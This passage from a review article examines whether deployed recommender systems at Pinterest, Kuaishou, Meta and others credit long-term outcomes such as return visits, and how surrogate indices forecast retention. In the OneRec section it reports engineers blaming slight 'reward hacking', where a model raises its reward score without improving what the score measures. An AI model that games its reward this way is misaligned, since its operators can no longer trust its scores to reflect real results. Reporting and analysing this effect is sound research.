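Two recent systems plan only within a single session. *RecoMind* (Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes one that Pinterest researchers built for a video feed. Its reward is the predicted probability that the user saves a video, and its γ is 0.75 per video, so a save ten videos later counts for 6% as much as a save now.

RecoMind learns in a simulator, so real users aren't exposed to its early mistakes. The simulator is the existing ranking model, which the team trained on 700 million sessions. At each step, it predicts whether the simulated user would watch, save or hide the video, or leave, and RecoMind learns from many sessions simulated this way. It can therefore learn only about delayed effects that the ranking model's predictions already imply. If the ranking model doesn't predict that people who have just fallen for clickbait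 are more likely to leave, RecoMind can't learn this from the simulator.

The live test covered 40 million users and produced the largest engagement gains of any system discussed here. People watched 8.85% more videos, watched 15.81% more videos for at least ten seconds, and saved 3.69% more. But the comparison was easy, because the control group's policy ranked videos only by the predicted chance of a save, not by a full value model with many terms, which left a lot of room to increase watching. In the simulator, users also hid 2.5% fewer videos, but the live results that Ben Ayed and colleagues list don't include hides, the only measure that would have shown annoyance.

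Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026), mostly at AI VK in Moscow, worked on the problem of weights over long sequences. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* uses a public dataset of five billion interactions with a music service. Each track earns a reward of 1 if the person likes it, plus a tenth of the fraction they listened to. Later rewards are discounted by γ = 0.9 per track, and the return ends with the session, defined as an unbroken run of recommended tracks.

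Unlike Chen and colleagues, who kept one factor of the importance weight, Matveev and colleagues kept up to ten. They had no live test, so they estimated from old records how the new policy would have done. Their main estimate combines reweighted records with predictions from a model of listeners. This approach is called doubly robust because the estimate is roughly unbiased if either the reweighting or the model is accurate.

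| Training method | Estimated return per session |
|---|---|
| Predict the next track | 0.6046 |
| REINFORCE without importance weights | 0.6130 |
| Predict the next track that the user liked or heard in full | 0.6184 |
| REINFORCE, one factor | 0.6250 |
| REINFORCE, ten factors | 0.6306 |
| REINFORCE, fifteen factors | 0.6295 |

Without the weights, reinforcement learning did worse than predicting what people would like next. With them, it did 2% better, and a little under half of that gain came from using ten factors instead of one. Beyond ten, the extra noise cancelled the benefit. All of these figures depend heavily on the estimator. Using reweighted records alone gave an estimated return of 1.4677 for the new policy, two and a half times the actual average of 0.5855 in the test data. Matveev and colleagues write that such estimates can't fully replace a live test.

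### Rewards that stand in for retention

Pinterest has also tried a simpler approach that doesn't use reinforcement learning, described by Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*. They looked for actions within a session that tend to come before more frequent visits, and had the ordinary ranking model predict those actions. The predictions are extra terms in the value model, much like the retentiveness term in the formula for a long-term score.

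To find good candidates, Wang and colleagues looked at people who had been active on no more than one day a week for two weeks, and asked what those who then became active on at least three days a week had done differently. Only about 4% made that change. Given one person who did and one who didn't, the model correctly identified which was which 65% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People who saved posts and followed chains of related posts tended to visit more later. People who clicked more tended to visit less, after adjusting for how many posts each person had seen. This is only a correlation, but it gives platforms a reason to doubt that clicks are a sign of future loyalty.

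The main new reward adds up the saves, downloads and screenshots later in the session, counting each one less the more steps later it comes. In live tests of three to four weeks, rewarding downloads and screenshots raised the number of sessions with a meaningful action by 0.36% and total time by 0.10%. Wang and colleagues also report that rewarding deeper sessions raised weekly active users by 0.1%.

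A second, negative reward penalises posts that people open and close almost at once without going on to do anything of value. It is the closest thing to a clickbait signal in any of these systems. The first version counted any view under one second. Overall results on the home feed improved, but when measured for longer, engagement and retention among less regular users began to fall. Pinterest then lowered the limit to half a second for those users. In a month-long test, sessions with a meaningful action rose by 0.16%, sessions without one fell by 0.40%, and people hid and reported fewer posts.

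The penalty suits clickbait that disappoints at a glance, but it would miss a misleading recipe that takes a minute to read and might penalize a picture that someone can take in within half a second. It also depends little on long-term credit, because the decisive information arrives within a second of the click and an ordinary ranker could predict it. The episode with less regular users is a better argument for tracking long-term outcomes, because a team that had stopped measuring early would have kept a penalty that was driving some people away.

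Li and colleagues, working at Kuaishou, instead follow the relationship between one user and one author. Each time the user encounters the author's content, the system picks a multiplier for that content's ranking score. It receives rewards when the user clicks, watches for a reasonable length of time, follows the author or sends a virtual gift, which costs the user money. The next step comes when the user encounters that author's content again, which could be weeks later.

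Tracking each pair of viewer and author makes clickbait easier to catch. It is hard to tell which of 2,100 posts made someone open an app less often, but much easier to see that a person who fell for an author's headline never watched that author again. Keeping records of so many pairs is difficult, however. In Kuaishou's logs, the system could connect a pair's encounter with their previous one only 47% of the time. Li and colleagues therefore trained another model to predict the state in which the pair would next meet and used its predictions in place of the real state, so much of the "lifelong" part of the value is a forecast.

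Li and colleagues twice tested the system live on a fifth of users. On the live-streaming feed of Kwai, one of Kuaishou's apps, revenue rose by 38.64% between July and October 2024, with a margin of error from 13% to 60%. The system used its values for follows and gifts in that test, so the result shows that it can find people who will pay. On Kuaishou's short-video feed, where the system used its value for watching, watch time rose by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021% over November and December. Even among a billion people, 0.021% is 210,000, fewer than the millions of additional active users that Li and colleagues say a gain of this size reflects.

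In simulation, the same method had raised watch time per session more than sixfold over an ordinary ranking model. RecoMind's gains in videos watched, by contrast, were larger live than in simulation, though its gain in saves was smaller. Simulated results are evidently a poor guide to live results, which can be better or worse.

### What "long-term satisfaction" means in practice

Papers in this field often present long-term satisfaction as their goal but measure something much narrower. For example, *LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation* (Xia, Peng and Wang, 2026) uses a language model to choose which categories to draw from and a reinforcement learner to pick the items. It measures "long-term user satisfaction" as the total number of clicks by a simulated user over at most 20 rounds.

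On one of the two datasets, the system scored 12.3, against 9.8 for the best alternative. Clicks per round were the same for both, at 0.72, so the whole gain came from longer sessions. The simulator cuts a session short when the same category keeps coming up, and the language model is designed to prevent that repetition. The experiment shows that the system can satisfy the simulator's rule, but a feed of varied clickbait would satisfy it equally well.

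| System | Stated aim | What earns a reward | How far ahead | Test | Return visits reported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Long-term satisfaction | Clicks, viewing and other activity | 4–10 hours | Live | No |
| Ie and colleagues | Long-term engagement | Engagement | A fixed number of days | Simulated and live | No |
| Ben Ayed and colleagues | In-session satisfaction | Predicted saves | One session | Simulated and live | No |
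| Matveev and colleagues | Long-term satisfaction | Likes and listening | One session | Offline | No |
| Wang and colleagues | Long-term engagement and retention | Later saves, downloads and screenshots; quick exits count against | Mostly one session | Live | Yes |
| Li and colleagues | Lifelong value of user and author | Clicks, views, follows and gifts | Repeated meetings | Simulated and live | Yes |
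| Xia and colleagues | Long-term satisfaction | Clicks | 20 rounds | Simulated | No |

Three of the seven systems stop counting rewards at the end of a real or simulated session, and the YouTube candidate generator stops within hours. None of these could learn that clickbait makes people visit less a month later, because they don't count rewards that far ahead. The two studies that report return visits found gains of 0.02% to 0.1%, though neither used a return visit as its reward. These gains are evidence that better short-term rewards can help retention slightly, but they provide little evidence about whether a system can trace a lost visit back to the post that caused it.

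None of the seven studies reports how much clickbait or false content people saw before and after the change. Pinterest's figures on quick exits, hides and reports come closest, but they would miss a false story that readers enjoy and save, and Pinterest's system would reward recommending that story. Clickbait, at least, would be easy to check. A platform could run a title detector like the one at Seznam.cz on everything the test and control groups saw, then compare the results.

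## Do generative sequence models assign long-term credit?

In its 2024 statement, Meta puts its hope in a "fully sequential" design. A generative recommender can take in thousands of past actions, but whether it learns which recommendations led to good or bad results weeks later depends on what its training rewards.

### How Meta's model reads a history

Meta's older recommenders described each user with thousands of features, many of them made by hand, such as how often the person clicked on posts about a given topic. Zhai and colleagues replaced these with one list in order of time:

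x₀, a₀, x₁, a₁, …, xₙ, aₙ

Each x is an item the platform showed, and each a is what the person did with it. The same list also includes facts that change slowly, such as the accounts someone follows. HSTU (Hierarchical Sequential Transduction Units), the network that processes this list, is a variant of the transformer with two changes that suit recommendation. It accounts for the time between entries, and it adds up the evidence from related items instead of averaging it, because someone who liked fifty cooking videos is probably more interested in cooking than someone who liked one.

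Meta uses the design for two jobs. To gather candidates, the model predicts which item the person will engage with next. To rank them, it reads the history and one candidate, and predicts what the person will do with that candidate. Training for the ranking job minimises a loss of this form:

loss = −Σ log p(aᵢ | x₀, a₀, …, xᵢ₋₁, aᵢ₋₁, xᵢ)

The loss is large when the model gave a low probability to what the person did, and close to zero when that probability was close to one.

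In live tests, the new ranking model raised Meta's main engagement measure by 12.4% and its main consumption measure by 4.4%. When used as an extra source of candidates, the design raised them by 6.2% and 5.0%. These are very large gains for a mature platform, where teams often consider a 0.1% gain a success.

Meta's design also kept improving with size, up to 1.5 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), while the old models stopped improving at about 200 billion. Each tenfold increase in training compute added about 4.5 percentage points to the share of cases in which the model's first 100 candidates included the item that the person engaged with next. Bigger models of this kind therefore predict the next click more accurately, including clicks on bait, but the scaling result gives no reason to think that they account for longer-term outcomes.

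### A click followed by a week's absence

Suppose someone uses a video app on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, opens a teaser on Wednesday, and then stays away for a week. The probabilities below are invented.

| Day | Item | Action | Predicted probability of that action | Loss | Visits in the next seven days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Recipe | Watches to the end | 0.5 | 0.69 | 2 |
| Tuesday | Bicycle repair | Likes it | 0.2 | 1.61 | 1 |
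| Wednesday | Teaser | Opens it | 0.3 | 1.20 | 0 |
| Thursday of the next week | News clip | Skips it | 0.6 | 0.51 | Not yet known |

The total loss is 4.02. Training reduces it by making the model more confident that similar people will open similar teasers, which raises the teaser's score the next time. If the person had come back the next morning instead of a week later and skipped the same news clip, with the same predicted probability, the total would be the same. If they had never come back, the last row would be missing. The loss therefore doesn't penalize the teaser when someone stays away for a week or leaves permanently.

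The timing of training can make this worse. Zhai and colleagues suggest creating training examples at the end of a user's request or session. An example created on Wednesday evening would record that the person opened the teaser, but not that they later stayed away.

A long history still helps with clickbait. When a person returns to the app, the model's input includes the teaser, the click and the time away. If people with such histories tend to ignore the next teaser, the model will learn to predict fewer clicks and rank teasers lower for them. But this works only once readers have become wary enough to stop clicking. Someone who keeps clicking teasers while enjoying the app a little less each month will keep getting them.

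A longer history gives the model more information for each prediction, but the loss determines what it learns to predict, and therefore how far credit reaches. To account for the teaser's contribution to the user's later absence, training would have to use something like the last column of the table. That column also gives the harmless repair video a low number, because the same absence followed it. The model would have to compare many users to learn that absences tend to follow teasers rather than repair videos.

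### Asking the model for a good outcome

One way to use the last column is to put it into the sequence. A decision transformer, a design that came from research on reinforcement learning, reads a list of the form

R̂₁, s₁, a₁, R̂₂, s₂, a₂, …

where s is the state, a is the recommendation, and R̂ₜ = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r_T is the total reward that followed, without discounting. As *Sequential Recommendation for Optimizing Both Immediate Feedback and Long-term Retention* (2024) explains, this turns reinforcement learning into ordinary sequence prediction. During training, the model learns which recommendations came before high totals and which came before low ones. When the system is live, engineers enter a high total as a prompt, and the model produces the kind of recommendation that used to precede it. In the example above, a prompt of 5 visits should steer the model away from the teaser, which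 came before 0.

This is close to what the Meta statement envisaged, and researchers have tried it for retention. *Future-Conditioned Recommendations with Multi-Objective Controllable Decision Transformer* (2025) describes one such system, by Zhao and colleagues, but notes that nobody had yet adapted the method to industrial platforms, where the mix of objectives constantly changes.

The method can also credit recommendations, including clickbait, with good outcomes they didn't cause. Suppose half of an app's users are devoted and half are casual. The old system showed teasers in 60% of the devoted users' slots and 20% of the casual users' slots. Devoted users come back 90% of the time and casual users 30%, whatever they see. Teasers then make up 40% of all recommendations but 50% of those followed by a return visit. A model that can't tell the two groups apart will show more teasers when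 prompted for a return visit, even though teasers have no effect. If the history reveals who is devoted, the false link disappears. This is the best argument for combining long histories with long-term outcomes, though no history records everything that makes people loyal.

Pinterest uses a simpler version of the idea. *PinRec* (Agarwal, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that gathers candidates according to a chosen "outcome", which here means the type of the person's next action, such as a save, a click or a visit to an outside website, rather than a long-term result. During training, the model is given the action the person took on the target item. When live, it produces separate candidates for each type of action, and engineers decide what share of the candidates each type gets.

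The control worked in a test on the home feed. Agarwal and colleagues kept the shares for other actions fixed and divided the remaining 80% between saves and clicks in five ways. As they moved candidates from clicks to saves, people clicked less and saved more. The best version led to 0.28% more sessions in which people did something, 0.78% fewer in which they did nothing, and 0.55% more time on the site. Agarwal and colleagues picked that version because it did best on the first measure, so 0.28% is probably a slight overestimate.

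A platform that knows saves are a better sign of loyalty than clicks could use PinRec to favor saves. Training PinRec can't reveal this, because the training target always falls within the same feed session. Engineers could add "came back within a week" to the list of outcomes, but they would then face the problem of devoted and casual users.

### Kuaishou's rewards

Kuaishou has gone furthest in using a generative recommender to run a large feed. Its model, OneRec, replaces the usual stages of gathering and ranking candidates. Each video has a code of three numbers between 1 and 8,192, and similar videos have similar codes. The model takes the user's history, up to 100,000 videos in compressed form, and generates the code of a video to show, one number at a time.

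Pretraining rewards the model for reproducing the codes of videos that appeared in people's feeds. Kuaishou's *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) identifies this as a limitation because the older recommender chose those videos, so the model learns to copy its choices.

Kuaishou therefore adds a stage of reinforcement learning. In an early version, *OneRec* (2025), a reward model judged whole sessions of videos, and the recommender learned from pairs of better and worse ones. In the later version, the system generates 512 candidate videos for each of a small sample of users, and a separate network gives each candidate a reward, r. The system then works out how far each reward lies above or below the average for that user:

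advantage = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Training uses the policy-gradient idea again, making videos with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. Unlike the systems that looked ahead, it treats each video as a complete episode, so a video's reward doesn't include anything that happens after it.

The reward, which Kuaishou calls the P-Score, is a personalised value model that a network learns from labels such as whether the person clicked, watched for a long time or liked the video. It can give more weight to likes from someone who rarely likes anything, but it contains no information about whether the person came back.

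In a one-week test, OneRec without the reward model did about as well as Kuaishou's old system. When the reward model picked the best of the videos OneRec suggested, time spent rose by 0.54% on the main app and 1.24% on Kuaishou Lite, a second version of the app. LT7, a seven-day measure of retention, rose by 0.05% and 0.08%, respectively. Kuaishou regards a 0.01% change in this measure as statistically significant.

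The reports also show that a model can improve its reward without improving much else. In one comparison, a change in training raised the predicted chance that people would watch the videos by 5.6%, but actual time spent in the app rose by only 0.04%. Kuaishou's engineers blamed slight "reward hacking", in which a model learns to raise a score without improving what the score is meant to measure. *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (2026) reports a similar result from a two-week live test of another system, in which better scores from a reward model brought no significant gain in the main engagement measures.

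The second version of OneRec reduces this risk by using what people actually did. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a reward that compares how long someone played a video with how long they usually play videos of similar length, so that long videos don't score higher merely because they are long. Roughly the top quarter of videos in each training batch get +1, videos the person marked as disliked get −1, and the rest get 0.

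Kuaishou chose playing time because it is plentiful and closely correlated with time in the app and with LT7. Similarly, Wang and colleagues at Pinterest found that the median time before people returned was about 2.2 hours shorter after sessions of more than five minutes than after shorter ones. But they caution that this is only a correlation, so keeping someone for another minute won't necessarily bring them back.

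The rule can also reward bait. On a feed where videos play automatically, bait can win attention by making people wait. Suppose a 40-second video promises a shocking ending and shows nothing of interest. Someone who usually watches such videos for 15 seconds waits until the end, feels cheated and swipes on. Unless they mark the video as disliked, it will probably earn +1, the same as a video they loved.

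Compared with the first version, OneRec-V2 raised time in the app by 0.47% on the main app and 0.74% on Kuaishou Lite, and raised LT7 by 0.07% and 0.03%, respectively. The results depended on the choice of reward. In a separate comparison on the main app, the older reward model raised comments by 15.5%, while the playing-time reward raised them by only 0.9% but did slightly better on time in the app.

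But when OneRec-V2 handled all requests in a test group, views of new videos without a track record fell by 44.7% on the main Kuaishou app and 36.7% on Kuaishou Lite. A reward that counts each viewing separately does not measure the effect on the platform's future supply of good videos.

Kuaishou's engineers write that their system relies on "rules linking short-term and long-term returns" and doesn't let the model optimise long-term value directly. They name direct optimisation as a goal for later work.

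### Why content-farm videos became rarer

OneRec, a generative model, provides the only figure in these reports for a reduction in low-quality content. Kuaishou has many "viral content farms", accounts whose videos are mostly reposted or re-edited from other people's and vary in quality. Kuaishou's engineers noticed that without suitable filters, OneRec gave these videos a significantly larger share of what people saw than the old system had, even though it did better on several business measures.

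They fixed this with a penalty. When the share of content-farm videos rose above a chosen limit, they multiplied the reward for each one by a number between 0 and 1:

new reward = α × old reward

People then saw 9.59% fewer of these videos, while watch time and time in the app stayed about the same. The reduction came from Kuaishou's own choices rather than from a long-term reward. The company had to decide that it wanted less of this material, identify the videos that counted, and set the limit and the size of the penalty. Facebook made similar choices when it demoted links to ad farms.

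The method has advantages over a filter added at the end, because the model learns to generate fewer of the videos in the first place. A platform with a good clickbait detector could treat clickbait the same way. But the result supports using hand-written penalties inside a generative recommender, and if anything it is evidence against the sequential design reducing such content on its own.

### A separate model that scores the candidates

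Engineers can also leave the generator unchanged and add a second model that scores its suggestions. The simplest way is to select videos with the reward model, as Kuaishou did in its first OneRec test. However, the second model can choose only from what the generator has already produced.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation*, apply the score earlier. As the generator writes a video's code, it normally keeps only the most probable beginnings, so it may drop a valuable but less likely video after the first number. Their system, which Kuaishou has deployed, scores every possible next number and changes the generator's probabilities:

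Q(j) ∝ P(j) · exp(R(j) / β)

P(j) is the generator's original probability for option j, R(j) is the option's estimated value, and β sets how closely the result must stay to the original probabilities. Suppose option A leads to a teaser and has a probability of 0.30, while option B leads to a solid video and has a probability of 0.10. If R is 0 for A and 1 for B, A's weight stays at 0.30. With β at 0.5, B's weight becomes 0.10 × e² = 0.74, so B ranks above A. With β at 2, B's weight is only 0.16, so A ranks above B.

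This may be the most practical place to add long-term credit. A platform could train R on return visits and change β at any time, without retraining the generator. But in the system Yang and colleagues describe, R reflects business measures such as clicks, long views, follows and virtual gifts. Similarly, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *OneMall* that the reward for Kuaishou's shopping recommender comes from the existing ranking model, so it can't account for outcomes later than those the model predicts.

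Terms such as "discount factor" and "credit assignment" can be misleading in this field because they have reasonable uses unrelated to long-term outcomes. *Spend Search Where It Pays* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains a value function with a discount factor and a target in the form of the Bellman equation, but each step is one number in the code of a single item. The sequence of steps ends when the code is complete, before anyone has seen the recommendation. In *From Interests to Semantic IDs* (2026), "credit assignment" means working out which of several model-written search queries found the right product.

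### Rewarding what people do after the click

The system that comes closest to tackling clickbait directly sends notifications. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HGenPush*, write that training on clicks alone fails to capture quality and satisfaction and leads to "clickbait recommendations". Their generative recommender, which chooses notifications for Kuaishou, therefore also learns from the session that follows a click. Each video the person watches in that session gets points:

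| What the person does | Points |
|---|---|
| Watches for a reasonable time, visits the author's profile or lingers over the comments | +2 |
| Likes, follows, shares or comments | +1 |
| Stops after a short time | −2 |
| Marks it as disliked | −5 |
| Reports it | −10 |

The system adds up each video's points and turns the totals into advantages by comparing them with the session's average. Suppose someone taps on a notification for a teaser and soon stops watching (−2), then watches a second video properly (+2), and watches and likes a third (+3). The average is 1, and dividing each video's difference from it by the standard deviation gives advantages of about −1.4, 0.5 and 0.9. Training then makes the system less likely to send the teaser as a notification and more likely to send the other two.

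But the comparison has a serious flaw as a defence against clickbait, because it penalises a teaser only when something better follows it. If the person closes the app right after the teaser, the session contains one video, whose score equals the average, so its advantage is zero. The advantage is also zero if every video in the session is equally disappointing. A notification that gets someone to open the app for three seconds and leave annoyed may therefore escape the penalty entirely.

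Even so, the reward helped. Compared with training on clicks alone, people finished 0.90% more of the videos and forwarded 7.57% more. Liang and colleagues also compared successive versions with Kuaishou's existing notification system:

| Version | Daily active users | Click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on clicks | +0.126% | +0.998% |
| With the reward for later viewing | +0.153% | +1.075% |
| With recommendations of trusted authors as well | +0.181% | +1.577% |

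About two thirds of the final gain in daily users came before the new reward, which added 0.027 percentage points. Recommending authors whom people trust added about as much. The click rate rose along with the number of users, so Kuaishou didn't have to choose between them. Liang and colleagues give clickbait as a reason for the reward, but they don't report how many of the notifications were clickbait before or after.

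The Chinese online shop JD has a related problem, since a click is worth little if it doesn't lead to a purchase. *GenRec* (2026) describes how JD used rewards to bring its model's recommendations closer to what people buy. Clicks and purchases rose significantly in a live test, but they also rose significantly with a version that didn't use the rewards. A purchase is a much easier target than retention because it usually comes soon after the click and concerns the same product.

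### How close do deployed systems come?

Two other papers report gains in retention. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Decoder OneRec*, gave Kuaishou's generator separate branches for watch time, shares and new videos, and raised the number of users still active after seven days by 0.19%. *AIGQ* (2026) describes a model that suggests search queries on the home page of Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. The model learned from clicks, and seven-day retention rose by 3.73% in a month-long test. This gain is much larger than the others, possibly because it counts people who returned to the suggestions rather than to Taobao as a whole.

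| System | What training rewards | How far ahead credit reaches | Live change in retention or daily users |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSTU | The next action | The current item | Not reported |
| PinRec | The next action, by type | The same feed session | Not reported |
| OneRec | Predicted engagement | The current video | +0.05% and +0.08% |
| OneRec-V2 | Playing time and dislikes | The current video | +0.07% and +0.03% over OneRec |
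| Multi-Decoder OneRec | Watch time, shares and views of new videos | The current video | +0.19% |
| HGenPush | Clicks and later viewing | The session after the click | +0.181% |
| AIGQ | Clicks on suggestions | The current suggestion | +3.73% |

Every system with a figure in the last column made people return more often, though none used return visits as a reward. As with Pinterest's rewards for saves and downloads, these gains suggest that better short-term predictions can help retention, not that a model has learned to assign long-term credit.

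Deployed generative recommenders thus have the sequential design that the 2024 statement describes, but they don't assign the long-term credit that was supposed to reduce clickbait and fake news. HGenPush comes closer because it accounts for the rest of the session as well as the click. Kuaishou's older, non-generative RLUR system optimized more directly for retention.

Part of the obstacle is a lack of data. The kind of reinforcement learning OneRec uses needs a reward for each of hundreds of generated videos, nearly all of which the user never sees. A platform can predict likes for unseen videos fairly well, because it has billions of examples of people liking or ignoring videos. It has no such examples of a video's effect on later visits, so it would need a trustworthy estimate of that effect before a generative recommender could learn from return visits.

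## Can long-term effects be measured well enough to train on?

To learn from return visits, a recommender would need to know how much each post affected whether a person came back. Return visits happen much later than clicks, and there are far fewer of them. When someone sees 70 posts in a day, the platform has 70 chances to record a click but only one record of whether they returned the next day. Whether they return also depends on events outside the feed and on how devoted they already were to the platform.

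### How many people would a test need?

Statisticians have a rule of thumb for the size of an experiment that compares two equal groups:

n = 16 · p(1 − p) / d²

Here n is the number of people in each group, p is the share who take the action being measured, and d is the true difference between the groups. A test of this size has about an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level.

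For clicks, n can be small. In the earlier example, 30% of people opened the teaser and 10% opened the plain post, so p and d are both 0.2, and 64 people per group are enough.

Suppose that half of an app's users return each day, and a change to the feed raises that to 50.1%. Then p is 0.5, d is 0.001, and n is 4 million people per group, which a large platform can manage. But if the gain comes equally from 200 impressions, each one contributes 0.000005, and detecting the effect of one impression takes 160 billion people per group, about twenty times the world's population. Platforms can remove some of the noise by adjusting for how active each person was before the test, but even if this halved the number, it would still be 80 billion.

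Real experiments have similar limits. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports a test at the music service Pandora with about 1.8 million listeners in each treatment group. The paper's margins of error suggest that a comparison of two such groups would reliably detect only differences of at least 0.5% in days listened. Most retention gains that recommender teams report are below 0.2%.

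A platform can test the long-term effects of a kind of content, even though testing each item separately is impractical. Facebook's holdout changed the amount of clickbait in whole feeds for two years, so the effects of many impressions added up. But such a test gives only one average for all clickbait and all users. To score each item for each user, the platform would have to estimate the individual effects from its ordinary records.

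### What ordinary records get wrong

From 2014 to 2016, Pandora ran an experiment on almost 35 million listeners, randomly varying how many audio ads they heard and keeping each person at the same level for 21 months. Goli and colleagues then checked what they would have concluded without the experiment by estimating the effect of ads from only the 18 million people in the control group. Those people also heard different numbers of ads, partly because advertisers wanted to reach some ages and cities more than others.

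| Method | Effect of one more ad per hour on hours listened | Effect on days listened |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised experiment | −2.1% | −1.9% |
| Simple comparison of listeners | −3.5% | −1.1% |
| Same, adjusted for age, zip code and earlier listening | −6.3% | −4.2% |
| Comparison based on advertisers' demand for each age group and city | −11.5% | −8.9% |
| Same listeners at the start and end | −6.6% | −2.4% |

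The last row covers only people who were already listening before the experiment, for whom the true effects were −2.3% and −2.1%. All four methods overstated the loss of listening hours, and adjusting for more facts about each listener made the estimate worse.

Goli and colleagues suspect that one cause was Pandora's limit on how often it played the same ad to one person. People who listened for many hours used up the ads available to them and then heard fewer per hour, so in the records it looked as if hearing fewer ads had made them listen longer. Clickbait could look harmless in a feed's records for a similar reason, if heavy users scroll further and see more of it.

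In the experiment, one more ad per hour raised the share of listeners who were paid subscribers at the end by 0.14 percentage points, presumably because they were paying to avoid the ads. The estimate from the records even had the wrong sign, with more ads appearing to reduce subscriptions. That error seems plausible, since annoyed listeners might lose interest in the service altogether.

The effect on listening also took 12 to 15 months to level off, by which time it was about three times as large as in the first month. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* describes a later Pandora experiment on more than seven million people, in which listening again took over a year to settle, while subscriptions took less than six months. Clickbait may be a similarly mild, repeated annoyance that drives people away as slowly as ads do.

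### Forecasting the outcome from early signs

Waiting a year is rarely practical, so economists have developed a way to forecast long-term effects. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines a short experiment with a historical dataset. The experiment records who got the change and measures how they behaved soon afterwards. These early measures are called surrogates. The historical dataset contains the same measures and the long-term outcome.

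From the historical data, the researcher estimates the average long-term outcome Y for people with early behaviour S and background X:

index(s, x) = E[ Y | S = s, X = x ]

The researcher then calculates this index for everyone in the experiment. If assignment was random, the forecast effect is

effect = average index in the treatment group − average index in the control group

In the simplest version, the index is a weighted sum. Suppose that in a platform's records, the return rate is 0.5 percentage points higher for each extra post a person opens per day and 2 points higher for each extra post they save per day. If a new ranking raises opens by 0.4 a day and lowers saves by 0.02 a day, the forecast gain in the return rate is 0.5 × 0.4 − 2 × 0.02 = 0.16 points.

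Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in Riverside, California, where researchers had followed participants for nine years. The programme raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over those nine years. An index built from the first 18 months, using data from three other places to link early and later results, produced an estimate of 6.1 points. Assuming that the average effect over those 18 months would last produced an estimate of 11.7 points.

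With only the first three months of data, however, the index gave 1.1 points, which was badly wrong despite a small 95% margin of error of about 0.6. Sigerson and colleagues warn that for online platforms, the margin of error from a surrogate index reflects chance but not the possibility that its assumptions are false.

### How clickbait breaks the forecast

The method needs three assumptions. The first is that nothing unmeasured affects both who gets the change and how they behave, which random assignment guarantees. The second, called surrogacy, is that once we know someone's early behaviour and background, knowing whether they got the change does not help predict the long-term outcome. The change must therefore work entirely through the measured behaviour, and no hidden trait, such as devotion to the app, may drive both that behaviour and the outcome. The third is that the relationship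 between early behaviour and the outcome is the same in the historical data as in the experiment.

Athey and colleagues use clickbait to show how this can fail. Suppose a shop has always run informative ads, and people who clicked on them often bought the product. The shop then tries a clickbait ad. Clicks rise, so an index based on clicks forecasts more sales, but the new visitors have no interest in the product. Adding a second surrogate, time spent on the shop's website, would reduce the error because these visitors leave quickly.

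The same can happen in a feed. In the example above, suppose the extra opens are on teasers, and disappointment lowers the return rate by 0.3 points without affecting opens or saves during the test. The true effect is then a loss of 0.14 points (0.16 − 0.30), although the forecast was a gain. Statisticians call it the surrogate paradox when a change improves the surrogate but harms the outcome. If devoted users also open more posts because they are devoted, the weight of 0.5 is too high and the true loss is larger.

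Using more surrogate metrics helps only if they capture users' disappointment with the content. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) notes that changes often affect outcomes in ways the surrogates don't capture. A new ranking algorithm also stays in place after the test, so it keeps affecting people in ways that their behaviour in the first week can't reflect.

Athey and colleagues prove that the two datasets cannot be used to test the assumptions when nobody has observed both the change and the long-term outcome in the same people. They therefore recommend building a library of cases in which researchers have checked an index against real long-term results. For clickbait, that library would contain little beyond the few experiments at Facebook and YouTube in which the effect changed sign.

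### Netflix's 200 tests

The largest public check of such forecasts is the Netflix study mentioned earlier, *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), which covered 1,098 variants of Netflix's personalisation algorithms. The researchers used the first 14 days of an outcome to forecast its average over 63 days, then compared the forecast with the actual average. Decisions made after 14 days matched those made after 63 days about 95% of the time.

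The 95% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because about 79% of the 63-day results showed no significant effect, and always predicting "no effect" would have been right that often. The forecasts found no significant effect in 86.5% of cases, so at least 7.5% of the conclusions must have differed and agreement could have been at most 92.5%, unless Zhang and colleagues counted the cases differently for each figure. The target also included the first 14 days, which make up 22% of the 63-day average, so part of what was being forecast was already known.

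Of the changes that the forecast would have led Netflix to launch, 79% had a significant benefit after two months, and none were significantly harmful. The forecast identified 65% of all the changes that had a significant benefit.

This is good enough for choosing what to launch. If short tests find 65% of the winners, a company needs about 53% more tests to find the same number, and cutting tests from two months to two weeks lets it run up to four times as many tests. Training a recommender is harder because it requires a value for each item the recommender might show, and a test of a whole algorithm doesn't provide one.

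### Simple surrogates, and how to game them

Netflix used early values of the same outcome it wanted to forecast. With this approach, a team forecasting the effect on daily users in six months would take the effect after a week and perhaps multiply it by a fixed factor. Participants in the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe generally found this simple approach hard to beat. They were sceptical of complicated indices because managers want to know why a number has changed.

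For retention, the factor has to be large. Workshop participants estimated that half of the eventual effect of a ranking change on social media appears after a month. If so, only about 15% appears after a week. A change that will eventually raise the return rate by 0.1 percentage points will have raised it by 0.015 points after a week, and detecting that takes about 180 million people per group instead of 4 million. Multiplying by a positive factor also can't correct a forecast that has the wrong sign.

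The simple approach of using early return visits to forecast later ones shortens the wait, but the platform still has to work out which post caused the visits. Clicks and saves are easier to train on because each belongs to a particular post, but they are less reliably linked to retention.

That link can also break once someone tries to exploit it. One workshop participant gave an example of "metric gaming". Suppose that in past experiments, changes that made people more active on day 7 also made them more active on day 60. A team could then send everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 would rise, but that rise would no longer predict a rise on day 60.

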